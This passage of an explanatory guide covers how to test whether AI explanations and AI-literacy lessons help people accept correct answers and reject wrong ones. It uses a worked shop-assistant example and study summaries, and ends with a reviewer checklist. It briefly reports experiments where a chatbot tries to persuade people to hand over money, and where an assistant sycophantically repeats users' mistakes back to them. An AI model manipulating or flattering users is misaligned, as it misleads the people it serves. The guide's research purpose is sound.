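Participants who know the test is about catching errors will look harder for them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) told students that the study was about motivation in solving puzzles, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

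### A worked example

Suppose the assistant answers correctly 80% of the time, and the shop tests two explanations against no explanation. A decision is right if the customer accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Without an explanation, customers accept 90% of correct answers and reject 20% of wrong ones, so the share of right decisions is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 76%.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers | Correct answers rejected per 1,000 answers |
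|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 80% | 76% | 160 | 80 |
| Explanation A | 95% | 90% | 78% | 180 | 40 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 45% | 75% | 90 | 160 |

A has the highest overall accuracy, but customers accept half as many wrong answers with B. The choice between them depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a correct one. If it is c times as bad, the total harm per 1,000 answers is 180c + 40 with A and 90c + 160 with B. The two are equal when c is about 1.33, and B is better above that. When c exceeds 2, A does more harm than showing no explanation.

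A customer who rejects a correct answer about the boots spends a minute checking the policy page, but one who accepts a wrong answer can lose the price of the boots, so the shop should choose B. If the assistant only suggests a shoe polish, accepting a wrong answer may be no worse than checking a correct one needlessly, and A would be reasonable.

A customer who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 80% of the time, more often than any of the three groups. A scores well because it moves people towards accepting everything, without helping them tell good answers from bad.

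The share of wrong answers in the test can also change whether A or B looks better. Many experiments make half of the answers wrong, to collect enough judgements of errors. With that mix and the same acceptance rates, 52.5% of decisions would be right with A and 67.5% with B. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the figures would be 91% for A and 79% for B. The shop should therefore measure the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, then combine them using its assistant's real error rate. Even this is approximate, because people may become less careful when errors are rare.

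A hundred judgements of wrong answers per version would be enough to detect B's drop from 80% to 45%. Detecting the three-point difference in overall accuracy between A and B would take about 3,000 judgements per version, and more if each person makes several.

### Agreement and checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had 1,626 people either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They also paid a bonus for accuracy that nobody could earn by copying the AI.

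On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation that highlighted the most influential words gave 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain over showing confidence on any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is correct. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, which may have taught them to be wary.

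Two members of that team, Fok and Weld, later proposed a reason for such results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person check the answer. Its example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. If the AI also draws the path, a person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A list of the features that most influenced the AI doesn't let the person check the answer. Even the drawn path can only confirm that there is a way out, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

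Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce that result without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

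On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A customer can check the answer "30 days" against the policy sentence beside it, even if the model never used that sentence. A loan officer can check the amounts the software counted, but no explanation lets the officer verify today whether an applicant will repay in three years.

Explanations may also help in ways other than checking. In *Knowing (not) to know*, explanations of an AI's prediction logic brought people's confidence closer to their performance, and people became better at choosing what to delegate to the AI. This happened only when the AI's logic differed from their own. The explanations seem to have made people doubt themselves, sometimes even when they were doing well.

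Fok and Weld also object to judging people by whether each answer turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to accept the AI's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. The two acceptance rates are therefore a fair way to judge a display over many answers, but not to judge whether one customer was careless.

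### Why satisfaction, trust ratings and quizzes can mislead

On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, 63% of people who saw expert-written explanations said the AI had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy was not measurably different. A team that asked users only whether the explanations helped would have adopted them. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants judged answers less accurately when they said the reasoning had helped.

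Trust ratings can miss a real effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 people act as a language model in training. These participants chose the next token, and then the reply that would earn a higher reward. Another 133 people watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason or choose a featured hotel.

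Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so trust ratings alone would have shown no difference between them. But the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play, with a plausible range from 4% to 65%. If half of people would normally give in, that reduction means about 37% would. The tutorial included examples of manipulation, so it may have worked by warning people rather than by helping them understand training. Refusing to give to charity also isn't a sign of better judgement.

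Lowering people's trust in AI can also fail to protect them from its errors. In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), making people warier of AI as a source lowered their general trust, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before.

A quiz shows whether people remember a fact, but they may not use it. Nearly every customer would tick "true" beside "The assistant can make mistakes", including those who then accept the assistant's wrong answer about how long they have to return an item. A low score can also mislead, because someone who can't explain what a token is may still open every source the assistant cites.

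Asking people to predict where the model will fail is a closer test of whether they can decide when to rely on it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found that teaching people a model's typical failures helped them anticipate its errors but didn't make the answers they gave with its help more accurate. They prefer to measure how well people anticipate errors, because someone can rightly distrust an answer and still be unable to solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues prefer to measure the accuracy of people's final answers, because success at a substitute task may not carry over to the real one.

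A test should record both whether users reject wrong answers and whether they find the right ones. In Puppart and Aru's study, students rejected 69 wrong suggestions from ChatGPT on maths puzzles but found the right answer themselves only 22 times.

### What teaching changes

A lesson can change how people explain a language model. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), first-year computing students in Finland trained a tiny model in a web browser as homework. Before and after the homework, they explained in writing why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. In 162 paired tests, mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10, while explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62.

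The study had no comparison group, and it didn't test whether students became better at judging answers. Some of what they learned may not apply well to other systems. Many students wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short, which is true of a model trained for minutes on a laptop. But when the shop's assistant gives the wrong return period, a failed search is a more likely cause. Pope and Tedre also counted "searches the web" as a misconception, although many current chatbots do search.

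Descriptions of language models can also change what people believe about them. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues ran a study of 470 US adults (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, 2026). Some watched a short video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, and the others watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which the models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

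People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were higher for cognitive and emotional capacities, but not for physical ones such as feeling tired. People who saw the machine or tool video didn't give lower ratings than people who saw no video. All three videos made people more confident in their ratings, by about half a point, so a lesson can make people more confident in a belief even when it doesn't correct that belief.

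The companion effect appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants. This makes the finding more reliable but doesn't show that the effect of one viewing lasts nine months. The participants also answered factual questions with help from Theta, the invented assistant from Kim and colleagues' experiment. They agreed with it 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen it accepted 57% of the contradictory replies, compared with 62% across all groups. Half of these replies gave the right answer, so accepting fewer of them isn't necessarily an improvement.

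Reading about ChatGPT can make people's decisions worse. Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their final school year either a general introduction or a longer text that also covered how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved eight puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19%, and felt better informed about how ChatGPT works. If ChatGPT had been right 80% of the time, students with these rates would have made the right decision 61% of the time after the longer text and 74% after the general introduction. The sample is small, but a company that only asked readers how informed they felt would have judged the longer text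 a success.

Practice seems more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging a chatbot's replies and asking again, using topics unrelated to the later test. Two days afterwards, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved science problems with a chatbot. They were offered suggested prompts, some of which left out important information. When pupils used one of these incomplete prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also judged more accurately whether replies were correct and gave modestly better final answers.

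Class timetables determined who attended, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop was also much longer than Puppart and Aru's text, and its length may matter as much as the practice. None of these teaching studies retested people's decisions weeks later.

Training users can also improve the assistant's answers. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment with 60 people in which training in how to write prompts made an assistant less likely to repeat users' mistakes back to them, but didn't stop it from doing so. A shop could teach customers to ask "What is the return period?" instead of "It's 60 days, isn't it?", but fixing the assistant would be better.

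Teaching people which tasks a model gets wrong may prevent fewer errors as models improve. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds of problem worth warning about for GPT-3.5, covering 38% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, they found only one kind, covering 11% of its errors.

### Better judges or only more confident

People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may be worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate about their performance. A second study, in which 452 people were offered money for accurate self-assessment,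 had similar results.

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's statement on the study, quotes one of the researchers as saying that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". The study doesn't establish that, because it measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves. People who overrate their knowledge may well overrate their answers too.

Self-ratings are a poor measure of what people know about AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that measured both self-rated and tested AI literacy, and found a correlation of only 0.055 between the two (plausible range −0.05 to 0.16). All three studies come from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it doesn't support using self-ratings in place of a test.

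The difference between self-reported and tested literacy may explain some conflicting findings. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who reported higher literacy relied more on an assistant, while earlier work with objective tests linked lower literacy to greater receptivity to AI. Verí also describes a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI that predicted students' performance on AI-assisted tasks better than their self-rated proficiency did. People may use AI better when they know more about it, but not when they only feel knowledgeable.

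A company should check whether an explanation works for people who know little about AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health chatbots, only people with high AI literacy became more confident in deciding whether to rely on the answers.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

- Which decision did the company want to improve, and did it write this down before the test?
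- Did the test include mistakes the product has really made, including ones that users are likely to believe?
- Did a randomly assigned group see the same answers without the explanation?
- Does the company report how often people accepted correct and wrong answers separately, and does it use the product's real error rate to combine them?
- How much worse is accepting a wrong answer than rejecting a correct one, and did anyone ask the people who bear the cost?
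- Does the claim of success rest on what people did, or only on how satisfied, trusting or well informed they felt?
- Can a user check the answer with what the explanation provides, and find the right one if it fails?
- Did the participants resemble the product's users, and did they make enough judgements to support the claimed difference?
- Did the company repeat the test after some weeks, and again after it last changed the model?
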